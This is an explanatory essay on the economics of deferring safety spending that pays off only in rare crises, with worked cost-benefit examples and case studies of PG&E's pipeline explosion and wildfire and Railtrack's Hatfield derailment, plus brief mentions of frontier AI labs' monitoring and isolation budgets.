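# Why organizations underinvest in AI safety infrastructure that matters only in a crisis

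## How a safety budget is decided when success means that nothing happens

Safety infrastructure is the equipment, staff, computing power and procedures that an organization keeps to prevent, detect or contain rare serious failures. On a railway, it includes ultrasonic inspection, which sends sound into the rails and uses the echoes to find cracks below the surface, so that engineers can replace a rail before it breaks. At a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), it includes the sealed-off computers where staff test a model that can write and run its own programs, and the software and people that monitor it. On most days, no rail would have broken and no model would have got out even without these precautions, so the day looks the same whether or not the organization paid for them.

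This makes the spending easy to put off. Engineers call maintenance deferred when a repair or renewal is not done by its due date, and the deferred work builds up into a backlog. Power companies, railways and nuclear plants have made decisions like this for generations, and accident inquiries have documented at length how they did so. Frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now make similar decisions about monitoring, isolation and the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The economics are much the same in all these industries, and simple arithmetic shows why a competent firm may decide against a safeguard that is well worth having.

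### When deferral counts as underinvestment

Every organization defers some purchases, and some of those are not worth making. An organization underinvests when it spends less than would be worthwhile, given what people knew at the time, if it counted expected losses to everyone. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

The test comes from the economics of accident law. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, defines the efficient level of care as the level that minimizes

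x + p(x)·ℓ

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and ℓ is the loss if the accident happens. Spending should rise until one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. An organization that stops short of that point underinvests, and one that goes past it spends money that would do more good elsewhere.

An accident after a safeguard is deferred does not prove that the organization underinvested, since a sensible decision can turn out badly. Nor does a long run without accidents prove that it spent enough. Judging the decision requires the cost of the safeguard, how much it lowers the probability of an accident, the total loss an accident would cause, and some record of what engineers and managers knew when they decided. A warning sign, meaning a fault, alert or near miss that reveals a weakness before a serious incident,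 changes what they know. It can therefore turn a reasonable deferral into underinvestment even though the equipment is no worse than before.

The test is less reliable for a frontier AI laboratory than for a railway. Past derailments and fires give some idea of how bad the next one could be, but nobody has such a record for the worst accidents that advanced AI might cause. *Dealing with Disasters*, from the Richmond Fed, reports the economist Martin Weitzman's view that ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down for disasters with a "fat tail", where the next event may be many times worse than the worst on record. With no ceiling on the loss, almost any amount of prevention can look justified.

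### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $20 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious accident from 2% to 0.5%. An accident costs society $5 billion in total. Courts, regulators and customers can make the firm bear $1 billion of that, and other people bear the rest.

The safeguard removes 1.5 percentage points of risk. To society that is worth 0.015 × $5 billion, or $75 million a year, nearly four times the $20 million annual cost. To the firm it is worth 0.015 × $1 billion, or $15 million a year. The firm would lose $5 million a year by buying the safeguard, so it defers the purchase. By the test above, it underinvests, even if everyone in the firm is careful and well informed.

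How much of the loss would the firm have to face before the safeguard paid for itself? The expected saving has to cover the cost, which gives

break-even loss = yearly cost ÷ reduction in yearly probability = $20 million ÷ 0.015 ≈ $1.33 billion

The firm would have to bear a little over a quarter of the harm before it bought the safeguard. If lawmakers raise its exposure from $1 billion to $1.3 billion, it still defers the purchase, but at $1.4 billion it buys. A real firm has many possible safeguards at different prices, so a rise in exposure would lead it to buy some of them and not others.

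So far the firm is certain to pay its share after an accident. Often it is not. The cause may stay in doubt, a contractor may take the blame, or the victims may be unable to prove their case. If q is the probability that the firm has to pay, the formula becomes

break-even loss = yearly cost ÷ (q × reduction in yearly probability)

For the safeguard to be profitable, a firm with an even chance of having to pay must face liability of $2.67 billion. If the chance is one in four, the liability must be $5.33 billion. That is more than the accident's total cost to everyone, so the safeguard would be unprofitable even if a court ordered the firm to compensate every victim in full. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell base their case for damages beyond compensation on this effect. They argue that courts should ordinarily award such damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance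 of escaping liability.

The legal rule also changes the break-even loss. The calculations above assume strict liability, under which the firm pays after any accident, even if it had bought the safeguard. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing. The safeguard then removes the whole 2% chance of having to pay, and the break-even loss falls to $20 million ÷ 0.02, or $1 billion, which is exactly the most the firm in the example can lose. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives the stronger incentive for this reason. This advantage depends on a court being able to tell afterwards whether the firm took proper care. A court can check whether a firm installed a valve much more easily than whether the people watching the gauges were alert.

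### What a manager can learn from quiet years

The firm in the example knows its probabilities. Real managers have to estimate them, and there is some reason to think their estimates are too low. After Hurricane Sandy flooded a substation in 2012, southern Manhattan lost power for almost a full working week because the grid had no alternate route into the area. Backup capacity looks like waste in normal times, but Michael Spence argues in *Underinvesting in resilience* that it is worth its cost unless one assumes unrealistically low probabilities of disruption, which he thinks people tend to do. His article is an opinion piece by a Nobel laureate in economics, and it appeals to expert estimates without giving any, but the tendency is easy to understand from the arithmetic of rare events.

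A manager who defers the safeguard for three years saves $60 million. Her chance of seeing no accident in that time is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94%. With the safeguard, it would have been 98.5%. No one can detect a difference of four percentage points from the experience of a single career.

She learns hardly more from ten years without an accident. The probability of ten such years is 0.82 if the yearly risk is 2% and 0.95 if it is 0.5%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should then put the chance of the lower rate at about 54%. It would take roughly 150 years without an accident to bring the odds in its favor to ten to one. Over a decade, a hundred similar firms would have about twenty accidents at the higher rate and about five at the lower, so anyone who collected the industry's figures could tell the two rates apart.

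Meanwhile, the benefits of deferral are immediate. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), which draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil, describes a "grace period" that supervisors often enjoy when they put off preventive maintenance. The machines run through the hours once set aside for servicing, so output rises and costs fall, and the effects of wear appear only later.

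Managers can draw the wrong conclusion before the effects of neglected work appear. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a plant needs six more productive hours a week from each worker, and managers press for them. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see all six hours, credit their own firmness, and overestimate its effect by a factor of three. These studies were about ordinary factory output, where the decay eventually shows up in yields and breakdowns. When an accident happens once in fifty years on average, everyone who made the decision may have left before the effects appear.

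### How rational people come to take too little care

Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, argue that much of this underinvestment would happen even if everyone involved reasoned well.

In the model behind their first argument, a decision maker does not know how often a dangerous fault occurs and chooses each period how much to spend on catching one before it becomes an accident. Each period without a fault lowers the estimate of how often faults occur, as it should under any sensible rule for updating beliefs. If extra care is worth more when the danger is greater, as they assume it normally is, spending falls with the estimate. They connect this to two inquiries. The commission on the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island found that, after years in which no member of the public was harmed, a belief that nuclear plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". The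 physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found "gradually decreasing strictness" in how criteria were applied at flight reviews. Twenty-four launches had succeeded before that one, and estimates of the chance of a catastrophic failure ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

Benoît and Dubra concede that a fall in care may be proper if it follows from correct updating, and that without an objective measure of the risk nobody can say for certain that it went too far. To explain how care could fall too far, they introduce an expert who sets the standard and an operator who carries it out. The expert can tell the operator her best estimate of the risk but cannot pass on all the knowledge behind it, so the operator's belief rests on less evidence and changes more with each good year.

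Suppose the expert and the operator both start by putting the annual risk of an accident at 2%, but the expert's estimate rests on the equivalent of 500 years of records and the operator's on ten. After ten years without an accident, the expert still puts the risk at 1.96%, while the operator, reasoning just as correctly from less evidence, puts it at 1%. If the operator believes that the safeguard in the worked example cuts the risk by three-quarters, he now expects it to remove 0.75 percentage points instead of 1.5. The break-even loss doubles to $2.67 billion, although nothing about the plant has changed. Benoît and Dubra expect the problem to be worst with novel technologies, where less is known at the start.

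Benoît and Dubra's second argument is about redundancy, which means adding backup protections so that an accident needs several failures at once. Their example is an incident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia. Operators moved a dangerous chemical into a standby tank without knowing that the tank's heating blanket was set to switch on. They did not check the temperature gauges because they saw no need to, warning systems failed to activate, and the tank blew. Benoît and Dubra suggest that the operators saw no need partly because there were so many other protections.

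In the model, a disaster happens only if an automatic device fails and every one of n people also fails. Each person weighs the effort of being careful against the chance that their own care will be what prevents the disaster. As n grows, that chance shrinks and everyone takes less care. Better automation has the same effect. Whether the whole system becomes safer depends on how quickly effort falls. In one numerical example, the safest number of people is five. Working through that example gives a 25% chance that all the human checks fail with one person, about 2% with three, and 1.65% with five, after which the chance slowly rises. An engineer who assumed that each of the five would be as careful as one person working alone would have calculated about 0.1%.

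The experiments they cite partly support this. Skitka and colleagues put people in simulated cockpits and found that crews of two detected irregularities at essentially the same rate as people flying alone. Parasuraman and colleagues found that an automatic system's level of reliability had no effect, which does not fit the model, although their participants did not know how reliable the system was. In the journal version, *On the Problem of Prevention* (2013), Benoît and Dubra reach a starker result, in which the probability of an accident stays constant while the system appears to become safer. They add that checklists can reduce the number of accidents.

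A third argument, in the earlier version, concerns elected officials but also applies to managers with short tenures. Voters judge an official's competence partly by whether his warnings come true. If even his higher estimate makes a disaster during his term less likely than not, he is better off acting as if the lower estimate were true. Benoît and Dubra apply this to New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. They use the historical record to estimate the chance of a hurricane of the strongest category at 2.4% over four years and 4.7% over eight, so an official who neglected the levees would very probably never be held accountable. They call this bet rational for the government but bad for the public, given the potential damage. A manager who defers for three years, with a 94% chance that nothing happens, is making much the same bet.

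### Perceived risk between disasters

A disaster interrupts this slide for a time. Hong, Wang and Yang (2020), in *Mitigating Disaster Risks in the Age of Climate Change*, model a society that does not know whether disasters are frequent or infrequent. Its belief that they are frequent jumps when a disaster strikes and drifts down again until the next one. Spending on protection rises and falls with this belief, so a disaster does more damage when it comes after a long calm.

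Hong and colleagues fitted their model to tropical cyclones. A typical exposed country in their data suffers a major strike about once every 7.4 years, and in the bad case climate change would more than double that rate. People initially put the probability of the bad case at 10.4%. One major strike raises this estimate to 20.7% and protective spending by about a tenth. By the model's formula, the estimate falls back to 10.4% after a little under five years without a major strike.

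Two cautions apply when extending this to a company's safety budget. First, the people in the model learn correctly, so the downward drift is not an error on their part. When private firms in the model underspend, the cause is externalities, meaning losses that fall on people other than the decision-makers. Second, industrial catastrophes are too rare to learn from in a few years, as people can from cyclones. With the probabilities of the worked example, one accident would quadruple the odds that the true yearly risk was 2% rather than 0.5%, and it would take about ninety years without an accident to justify returning to the original odds. If a company relaxes five years after a catastrophe, learning from experience cannot be the whole explanation. Either the people in charge began with very little evidence, like the operator above, or something else is pushing the budget down.

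### Other causes

The cases show five further pressures at work, often several at once.

- Externalities: in the model of Hong and colleagues, firms put sandbags around their own buildings and spend nothing on protection that everyone would share.
- Limited assets: a firm cannot pay out more than it has, so liability beyond that sum does not deter it.
- Unverifiable spending: an insurer that cannot tell how well a utility trains its operators, to take Shavell's example, cannot reward good training with a lower premium.
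- Competition: a company that pays for a safeguard its rivals skip has higher costs or slower products than they do.
- Credit: firms promote people who rescue troubled projects, and one project leader told Repenning and Sterman, "that's how I got where I've gotten", while those who prevent the trouble have nothing to point to.

### Famous failures as evidence

Most evidence on deferred safety spending comes from accident investigations, which are a biased sample. Suppose a hundred firms each spend three years putting off the safeguard in the worked example, and about six have an accident. Investigators go to those six and find postponed work, ignored memos and managers who cut the budget. They don't go to the other ninety-four, which may have had the same memos in their files. Nobody investigates the accidents that safeguards prevented, either.

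Reading only about the six collapses makes deferral look more dangerous than it usually is. In *Making the Numbers?*, Repenning and Henderson (2010) modeled firms that cut long-term investment to meet earnings targets. A firm with capabilities above a critical threshold suffers few lasting consequences, but the same cut can start an accelerating decline in a firm below it. The later journal article of the same title starts from research in which firms that make such cuts are often rewarded. Both works concern business performance in general, not safety, but they suggest that an outsider who studies only collapses would miss the firms that deferred investment without lasting harm.

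The sample also doesn't show whether the safeguard was worth its cost. At $100 million a year instead of $20 million, it would cost more than the $75 million it is worth to society, and all hundred firms would be right to refuse it. Six of them would still have an accident, and investigators would find the same memos.

Two of the nine cases are meant to correct for this. American railroads took decades to adopt automatic train braking, and the question is whether that delay was underinvestment at all. The nuclear power industry, by contrast, found ways to keep paying for safety through its quiet years after Three Mile Island.

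## Pacific Gas and Electric: the San Bruno explosion and the Camp Fire

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to most of northern and central California. It is a private company with a monopoly in its territory, so regulators decide what it may charge. The California Public Utilities Commission sets most of its prices, and a federal commission sets those for its high-voltage lines. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. In 2018 one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed more than eighty. Customers had been paying for the upkeep of both the gas and electric systems.

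### How a utility profits from work it does not do

Every few years a utility submits a forecast of its costs. The regulator holds hearings, usually trims the forecast, and sets prices that should bring in the approved sum:

approved revenue = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

Customers repay operating expenses, including inspection and repair, with no profit added. Shareholders earn a return on the rate base, which is the value of the company's pipes, towers and other investments, less depreciation.

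The approved forecast fixes the company's income but does not oblige it to do the work. If the regulator allows $100 million a year for inspection and the company spends $90 million, it has $30 million more after three years, before tax. If it spends $110 million a year, its shareholders lose the same amount. This arrangement makes sense because a company that could recover whatever it spent would have little reason to economize. But the saving looks the same in the accounts whether engineers found a cheaper way to test a pipe or left it untested. A cheaper method lowers the next forecast, so customers eventually benefit, but if the company deferred the work, it can request the money again, and customers then pay for it twice.

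Advance funding for a safeguard therefore gives the company no added incentive to buy it. In the previous section's example, the firm still saves the full $20 million by not buying the safeguard, and its break-even loss is still $1.33 billion.

Capital spending brings a different temptation, because a larger rate base earns more profit. The district attorney of Butte County, where the Camp Fire burned, gave a hypothetical example in a 2020 report, which The Utility Reform Network (2020), a group that represents customers, attached to a filing with the state. A company could repair a part for $1,000 out of its expense budget. If it replaces the part for $10,000 instead, it charges customers about $10,500 and keeps the unspent $1,000 as profit. Inspection earns the company nothing, and doing less of it adds to profit.

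### San Bruno, 2010

On the evening of September 9, 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline tore open under a residential street in San Bruno. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, recorded a crater 72 feet long and a 3,000-pound piece of pipe 100 feet away. The fire destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70.

When PG&E moved this stretch of line in 1956, its crews put in several short pieces of pipe, one of which had a lengthwise seam that was visibly welded only part of the way through. In 2010, badly planned electrical work at a control terminal let the pressure rise, and the seam gave way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also blamed a program for checking old pipes that failed to find the defective section. It said state and federal regulators had contributed by exempting existing pipelines from pressure tests that would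 probably have exposed the flaw. PG&E then took 95 minutes to shut off the gas, which the board called "excessively long", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Faults 54-Year-Old Welds in San Bruno Blast* (2011).

PG&E argued that the accident came from an old mistake that nobody could have known about, not from a decision to defer safety work. Its lawyer told the state commission that once the pipe was in the ground, no operator acting reasonably would have prevented the accident. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), the commission's office for customers, answered that PG&E had chosen its inspection method by price. The company could have sent an instrument through the pipe, but for most of its system it relied on a cheaper method that looks for signs of outside corrosion. PG&E later admitted that the instrument would have shown the defects in this line. In the same brief,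 the Division accused the company of dropping a program to replace 15 miles of pipe a year and replacing a total of 25 miles over the next eleven years.

An opponent wrote the brief, but the admission about the instrument is hard to explain away. The NTSB concluded that gas accidents in San Francisco in 1981 and Rancho Cordova in 2008 had already revealed many of the same organizational weaknesses.

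### Approved and actual spending

The commission hired Overland Consulting, a utility auditing firm, to compare what regulators had approved for PG&E's gas transmission and storage business with what the company spent. PG&E hired Matthew O'Loughlin of the consultancy Brattle to dispute the result. The audit's manager accepted some of O'Loughlin's corrections and revised the figures. *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (Harpster, 2012) compares the revised figures with O'Loughlin's.

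| | Overland, revised | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses against the approved sum, 1997–2010 | $40 million under | $19 million over |
| Capital spending against the approved sum, 1997–2010 | $117 million under | $262 million over |
| Revenue beyond what the allowed profit required, from 1999 | $435 million | $479.5 million |
| Average return on equity, from 1999 | 14.3% | 14.6% |

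Part of the gap in operating expenses comes from $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the explosion, which O'Loughlin counted and Harpster did not. Most of the rest comes from disagreement over how to work out what regulators had approved in years when a settlement set a total without itemizing it. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* still concludes that PG&E spent at least the authorized amounts.

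Even by Overland's figures, the shortfall was modest, at about 4% of approved operating expenses and 7% of approved capital. Of the $435 million surplus, $244 million matches revenue that came in above forecast, so the surplus should not be read as money taken from safety. Yet the business was earning 14.3% on equity against an allowed return of about 11%, so it could have paid for all the approved work and more. Overland estimated that capital spending in 2009, the year before the explosion, was $50 million below the approved level, a fifth of the total.

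Comparing the two sums cannot settle whether PG&E underinvested, because the approved sum may have been too low or too high. It does rule out the excuse that customers would not pay. Claims Journal (2013) reported that in a second Overland audit, of PG&E's smaller gas lines, the auditors could not say exactly how PG&E had spent the money, and that the company disputed some of their findings.

### The $1.6 billion penalty and the conviction

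In April 2015 the commission imposed the largest penalty in its history. Its proposed decision, published by the California Public Utilities Commission (2015) a month earlier, counts 2,425 violations, some of which had lasted nearly 60 years, and says that PG&E deferred needed pipeline work even though the commission had let it charge customers for such investment. Shareholders had to pay all four parts:

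- $850 million for future gas safety improvements, on most of which they would earn no profit
- $400 million in refunds to gas customers
- $300 million as a fine to the state
- about $50 million for more than 75 specific safety measures

Two administrative law judges had proposed $1.4 billion in penalties, including a $950 million fine. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that the commission's president, Michael Picker, raised the total but cut the fine, arguing that a larger one would raise costs for customers. A regulator that depends on a monopoly to supply gas cannot punish it as freely as customers can punish a shop by buying elsewhere.

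In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of violating pipeline safety regulations before the blast. According to KQED's *PG&E May Have Dodged Probation Violation by Striking Deal With Butte County*, the sentence was a $3 million fine, $3 million of advertising to publicize the conviction, 10,000 hours of community service by employees, and five years of probation during which the company was to commit no further crime.

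### The Camp Fire, 2018

Less than two years into that probation, on the morning of November 8, 2018, an iron hook broke on a tower of the Caribou-Palermo line, which runs through the Feather River Canyon in the Sierra foothills. The hook held up a string of insulators that supported a live cable. The cable swung against the tower, and the electric arc dropped molten metal into dry brush. High winds drove the fire seven miles to the town of Paradise within an hour and a half. It destroyed about 18,800 structures. The criminal case covered the deaths of 84 people, many of them old or disabled and unable to leave without help. The official count, which BTW Media (2026) repeats, is 85.

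The district attorney's report draws on a grand jury that heard nearly a hundred witnesses. It is a prosecutor's account, written partly to support sentencing, but PG&E pleaded guilty to every count in the grand jury's indictment.

The hook dated from about 1921, and PG&E had owned the line since 1930. Each time the wind moved the cable, the hook rubbed against the steel plate it hung from. The hook was originally fifteen-sixteenths of an inch thick, and about fourteen-sixteenths had worn away when it snapped. An engineer calculated that 97 years of canyon wind would cause this much wear.

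PG&E had found worn hooks before the Camp Fire. In 1987 its laboratory examined one from a tower in the San Francisco Bay Area, probably part of the same original line, and supervisors sent photographs to line inspectors as a warning. Someone at PG&E also bolted new plates onto the tower that failed, because hooks had worn away the original holes, but left the old hooks in place. PG&E could not produce a record of this work, so its date is unknown. Months before the fire, PG&E again found severely worn parts in the Bay Area, according to ABC10's *PG&E knew old power line parts had 'severe wear'*.

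Inspections also became rarer. Under the 1987 policy, crews patrolled the line three times a year and climbed 5% of its towers annually. In 1995 PG&E ended routine climbing and cut the schedule to one ground inspection and one flight every two years. From 2005 it required one detailed inspection every five years, with a yearly patrol in between. A 2003 survey of utilities around the world found that most climbed their towers, on average every 4.2 years. Claims Journal (2019) reported that state investigators found that no crew had climbed the failed tower for at least 17 years and that replacing the hook in time could have prevented the fire.

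The remaining inspections also became less thorough. PG&E's finance staff divided the inspection budget by the number of towers to set a standard time, so a tower beside a road got the same time as one at the top of a steep trail. An employee who worked on these allotments admitted that he knew nothing about inspecting lines. The 2014 inspection of the Caribou-Palermo line was allotted 89.5 hours but took 121, and a secretary then moved some of those hours to other projects. Supervisors' bonuses depended partly on keeping to the inspection budget. The inspectors had no formal training in judging wear, and no drawings showing how snugly the hooks on this line had originally fitted. From this the district attorney inferred that PG&E saved money by inspecting less thoroughly. No document states such a policy, but the time allotments and bonuses would have encouraged staff to do this.

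In 2007 a PG&E employee asked for $800,000 to begin replacing part of the line, writing that failure was "imminent". Managers approved $200,000, spent nearly $800,000 anyway on studies and an access road, and canceled the project in 2009 when it fell below the cutoff for the next year's budget. The project manager protested that PG&E might end up picking fallen towers out of the canyon. But replacing that section would not have prevented the Camp Fire, which started when a hook broke almost twenty miles away along the line. Both employees also later said they had exaggerated to win the money. PG&E's inaction in 2012 is stronger evidence of underinvestment. That year five towers about four miles from the fatal one collapsed in a storm, and a PG&E engineer advised checking similar foundations on the line, but nobody did.

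PG&E's yearly capital spending on electric transmission rose from about $406 million in 2007 to more than $1.1 billion in 2016, so the company was not short of money for its network as a whole. Managers chose projects mainly by reliability, meaning how often a line went out, for how long, and for how many customers. A remote line ranks low on that measure, which does not include the danger to homes that a fire from the line could reach.

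### Deaths, bankruptcy and settlement

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It estimated that the Camp Fire and the fires of 2017 could cost it more than $30 billion, according to CBS News' *Cal Fire*. In June 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. The criminal fine was about $3.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individual. They described decisions made by committee, with the tower division and the line division each assuming the other was responsible for the hooks.

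Under the bankruptcy plan, PG&E set up a trust for fire victims with a nominal value of $13.5 billion. Half of that was in PG&E shares, so the victims' compensation depended partly on the company's share price. The trust paid roughly 70% of the value of the claims it approved. The state commission set a $200 million fine for the fires, then suspended it because PG&E was in bankruptcy.

### Why the earlier penalty did not prevent this

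One reason is that the 2015 penalty was almost entirely about gas. Its $850 million went into pipelines, and it did not require anyone to inspect a power line. The penalty also came between detailed inspections of the Caribou-Palermo line. The last had been in 2014, and on a five-year cycle the next was due in 2019, so between the penalty and the fire the line got only yearly patrols by air.

The pressure to save money continued after the penalty. In October 2015, six months later, an email about that year's tower budget listed repairs of "severe deterioration" among the work PG&E would probably not be able to do. An August 2016 email referred to "Expense reduction pressures being pushed down on Transmission Operations for 2017". The emails do not show that the penalty caused the cuts, and the same pressure had existed before it.

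A bigger fine would probably not have helped much, because PG&E already faced huge losses. California courts can make utilities pay for property their lines burn even if the company was not careless. For a $30 billion fire, a $20 million safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a fire by one in 1,500. Within six days of the Camp Fire, PG&E's crews were climbing towers on the line that started it and similar lines, and the wider inspections that followed found thousands of unrecorded faults. Since the company had both a strong financial reason to inspect and the means to do so, either its managers thought such a fire far less likely than it was, or the people who set the hours for inspection did not bear the losses. The district attorney's report contains evidence for both explanations.

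William Alsup, the federal judge who supervised PG&E's probation, ordered the company to keep better records of the condition of tower parts, improve its inspections and check that crews had really made them. He wrote in 2020 that PG&E had "cheated on maintenance of its grid" to enlarge dividends, bonuses and political contributions, and that its fires had killed at least 108 people in three years. His supervision ended in January 2022, when the five-year probation ran out.

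### Financial pressure and injuries at other companies

PG&E is one company with an unusually bad record, but two statistical studies have tested whether financial pressure makes workplaces more dangerous in general. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from individual workplaces to the finances of the firms that owned them. Badly run firms might be both short of cash and dangerous, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for changes in cash that had nothing to do with safety. Injury rates rose after firms lost cash and fell after they gained it. Firms with more injuries were also worth less, so cutting safety spending did not obviously benefit shareholders.

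Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, studied the pressure to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts, which companies can face even when they aren't short of cash. About one in 24 workers was injured or fell ill in a year at companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, a difference of about 12%. A narrow beat often means that managers strained to meet the forecast, and at these companies workloads had risen and discretionary spending had fallen. The gap was smaller where unions were stronger and where insurance premiums depended more on injury claims.

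Neither study is an experiment, and both concern injuries that happen every year, not disasters that happen once in decades. The temptation to cut safety spending could well be stronger for rare disasters, because premiums don't rise after a year without one. This is an inference from the premium result, and Caskey and Ozel did not test it.

### The one-way balancing account

Regulators can use a one-way balancing account to keep a company from profiting by underspending. The regulator approves a sum for a stated purpose, the company records what it spends on that purpose, and any money left over goes back to customers. If the company spends more than the approved sum, its shareholders pay the difference. A two-way account also lets the company recover overspending from customers, usually after a review.

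In the worked example, a one-way account removes the firm's incentive to skip the safeguard. The firm must return the $20 million if it doesn't spend it, so even a small chance of liability is enough reason to buy the safeguard. The account works best when the task is easy to count, such as miles of pipe tested.

The Camp Fire shows the limits of a one-way account. The California commission could not have protected the Caribou-Palermo line's inspection money this way, because the federal regulator set the rates for high-voltage lines. Even if it could have, PG&E might still have spent all the money on helicopter flights too quick to reveal a worn hook. And once inspectors have used up the account, shareholders must pay for each further fault they find, just when the company most needs to keep looking. Raising the approved sum helps only if the regulator can tell a good inspection from a poor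 one.

An audit published by the California Public Utilities Commission (2024) found that PG&E had also reported inaccurate information about its balancing accounts. Auditors can at least check the physical traces that gas tests and tower climbs leave, whereas outsiders had less evidence for judging OpenAI's promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research.

### Wildfire spending and the state fund since 2019

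Since the Camp Fire, PG&E has stopped underspending. Its 2020 capital spending on safety, reliability and maintenance was 20% above the approved level, according to a California Public Utilities Commission review. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (2021), a state department set up that year, now also releases reports in which auditors compare wildfire spending with earlier approvals.

In July 2019 California created a wildfire fund of about $21 billion, half from a charge on customers' bills and half from the shareholders of the three large private utilities. It pays claims beyond the first $1 billion of losses, so that a single fire need not bankrupt a utility and leave victims waiting in court. But the fund weakens deterrence, because a utility has to repay it only if regulators find that it ran its system imprudently, and repayment is capped for a company with a state safety certificate.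 The certificate also makes it easier to pass fire costs on to customers.

The state's decision to issue a certificate therefore matters a great deal. In 2020, the Utility Reform Network asked the state to refuse PG&E one, weeks after the company pleaded guilty to manslaughter. It pointed out that PG&E was relying on a March 2019 safety assessment that had reviewed only six of more than sixty earlier recommendations. The state issued the certificate in January 2021.

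The Eaton fire, which burned in Southern California Edison's territory near Los Angeles in January 2025, threatened to use up California's wildfire fund. That September the legislature added $18 billion, again split between customers and shareholders, and asked for a report by April 2026 on other ways to share the cost of disasters.

Customers have paid for much of the new prevention work, and some of it has been more worthwhile than the rest. *Risk-Cost Tradeoffs in Power Sector Wildfire Prevention* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2024) compares three measures PG&E has taken on its local lines: clearing more trees, burying lines, and using "fast-trip" settings, which cut the power almost instantly when a line touches something. Fast-trip settings prevented damage at a far lower cost than the other two, even allowing for the extra blackouts they cause.

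Burying a line removes nearly all of its fire risk and spares people the blackouts. It is also a large capital investment, on which a utility normally earns a return for decades, while changing a switch setting adds almost nothing to the rate base. In 2021, PG&E announced that it would bury 10,000 miles of line. Its regulator, which once had to worry that PG&E was keeping money meant for inspection, now has to consider whether the company is spending too much on the projects that earn it the most.

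## Railtrack and the Hatfield derailment, 2000

On October 17, 2000, a rail broke under an express train traveling from London to Leeds at 115 mph, derailing most of the train just south of Hatfield. Four people died and more than seventy were injured. Railtrack, the private company that owned Britain's rail network, had known for months that the rail was cracked, and a replacement had been lying beside it since April. By the following spring, the accident had cost Railtrack more than it spent in a year on maintaining the whole network, and within a year of the accident the company was in administration, a form of insolvency. Unlike PG&E, Railtrack had not underspent its forecasts overall.

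### Who owned the track and who looked after it

British Rail, a state company, ran both trains and track until the government broke it up in the 1990s. Railtrack took over the track, signals, bridges and stations in 1994, and the government sold it to investors in 1996. Its income came mostly from access charges, the fees that train companies paid to use the network. *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (National Audit Office, 2000) puts these fees at £2.3 billion in 1998–99. The train companies received £1.5 billion in public subsidies that year, so taxpayers indirectly supplied much of the money. In 1995 a regulator set the charges for the years to 2001. As with PG&E's prices, this fixed the income in advance, and Railtrack kept whatever it did not spend.

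Contractors maintained Railtrack's lines. The engineering company Balfour Beatty maintained the line through Hatfield, while a different contractor was to replace the rail (Rail Magazine, *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era*). Much of British Rail's engineering knowledge also went to the contractors. The engineer Roger Kemp, drawing on the official investigation, describes how this affected Railtrack's ability to supervise them (*Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*). The manager in charge of quality standards for the zone told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety", although his job description required excellent knowledge.

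Under its contracts with the train companies, Railtrack earned a bonus if it caused less delay than in 1995–96 and paid a penalty if it caused more. It earned a bonus in each of the next three years, including £25 million in the third. The regulator then threatened to fine Railtrack £4 million for every percentage point by which it missed a new target for cutting delays. In March 2000 Railtrack expected to cut delays by 10% against a target of 12.7%, which would have meant a fine of about £11 million.

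Replacing a rail means closing the line, and running trains safely over a bad rail means slowing them. Railtrack had to pay for the resulting delays at once, while a cracked rail cost it nothing as long as it held. The Health and Safety Executive, the safety regulator, had warned the company not to reduce delays by cutting safety margins.

Pressure to pay dividends is harder to trace. The 1996 sale prospectus projected £10.5 billion of maintenance and renewal between 1995 and 2001. The regulator worried at first that Railtrack was spending less, but by March 2000 the company expected to exceed the projection by £750 million. Railtrack's *2000 annual reconciliation statement* (2000), later published by its successor, Network Rail, lists renewals of £1,285 million against a forecast of £1,180 million. Shareholders may have gained from slow spending in the early years, but by 2000 Railtrack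 was not underspending against the projection given to investors. That projection was a weak measure because nobody had established how much work the network needed.

### Broken rails and what the regulator knew

When the regulator set the access charges, it did not agree with Railtrack how much track the company would renew. It had no planned mileage to compare with the actual mileage, so it monitored total spending instead. It did have counts of broken rails. A minister gave Parliament these figures for Railtrack's network (Hansard, 2001).

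| Year | Broken rails |
|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 752 |
| 1996–97 | 709 |
| 1997–98 | 755 |
| 1998–99 | 952 |
| 1999–2000 | 919 |
| 2000–01 (provisional) | 618 |

Railtrack blamed the rise on freight traffic and denied that it was neglecting the network. Its explanation had some merit. From 1995–96 to about the time of the audit, passenger traffic grew by 27% and freight by 35%, so rails broke about as often per train as before. But the number of broken rails barely changed for three years and then jumped by 26% in one, which steady growth in traffic does not explain well.

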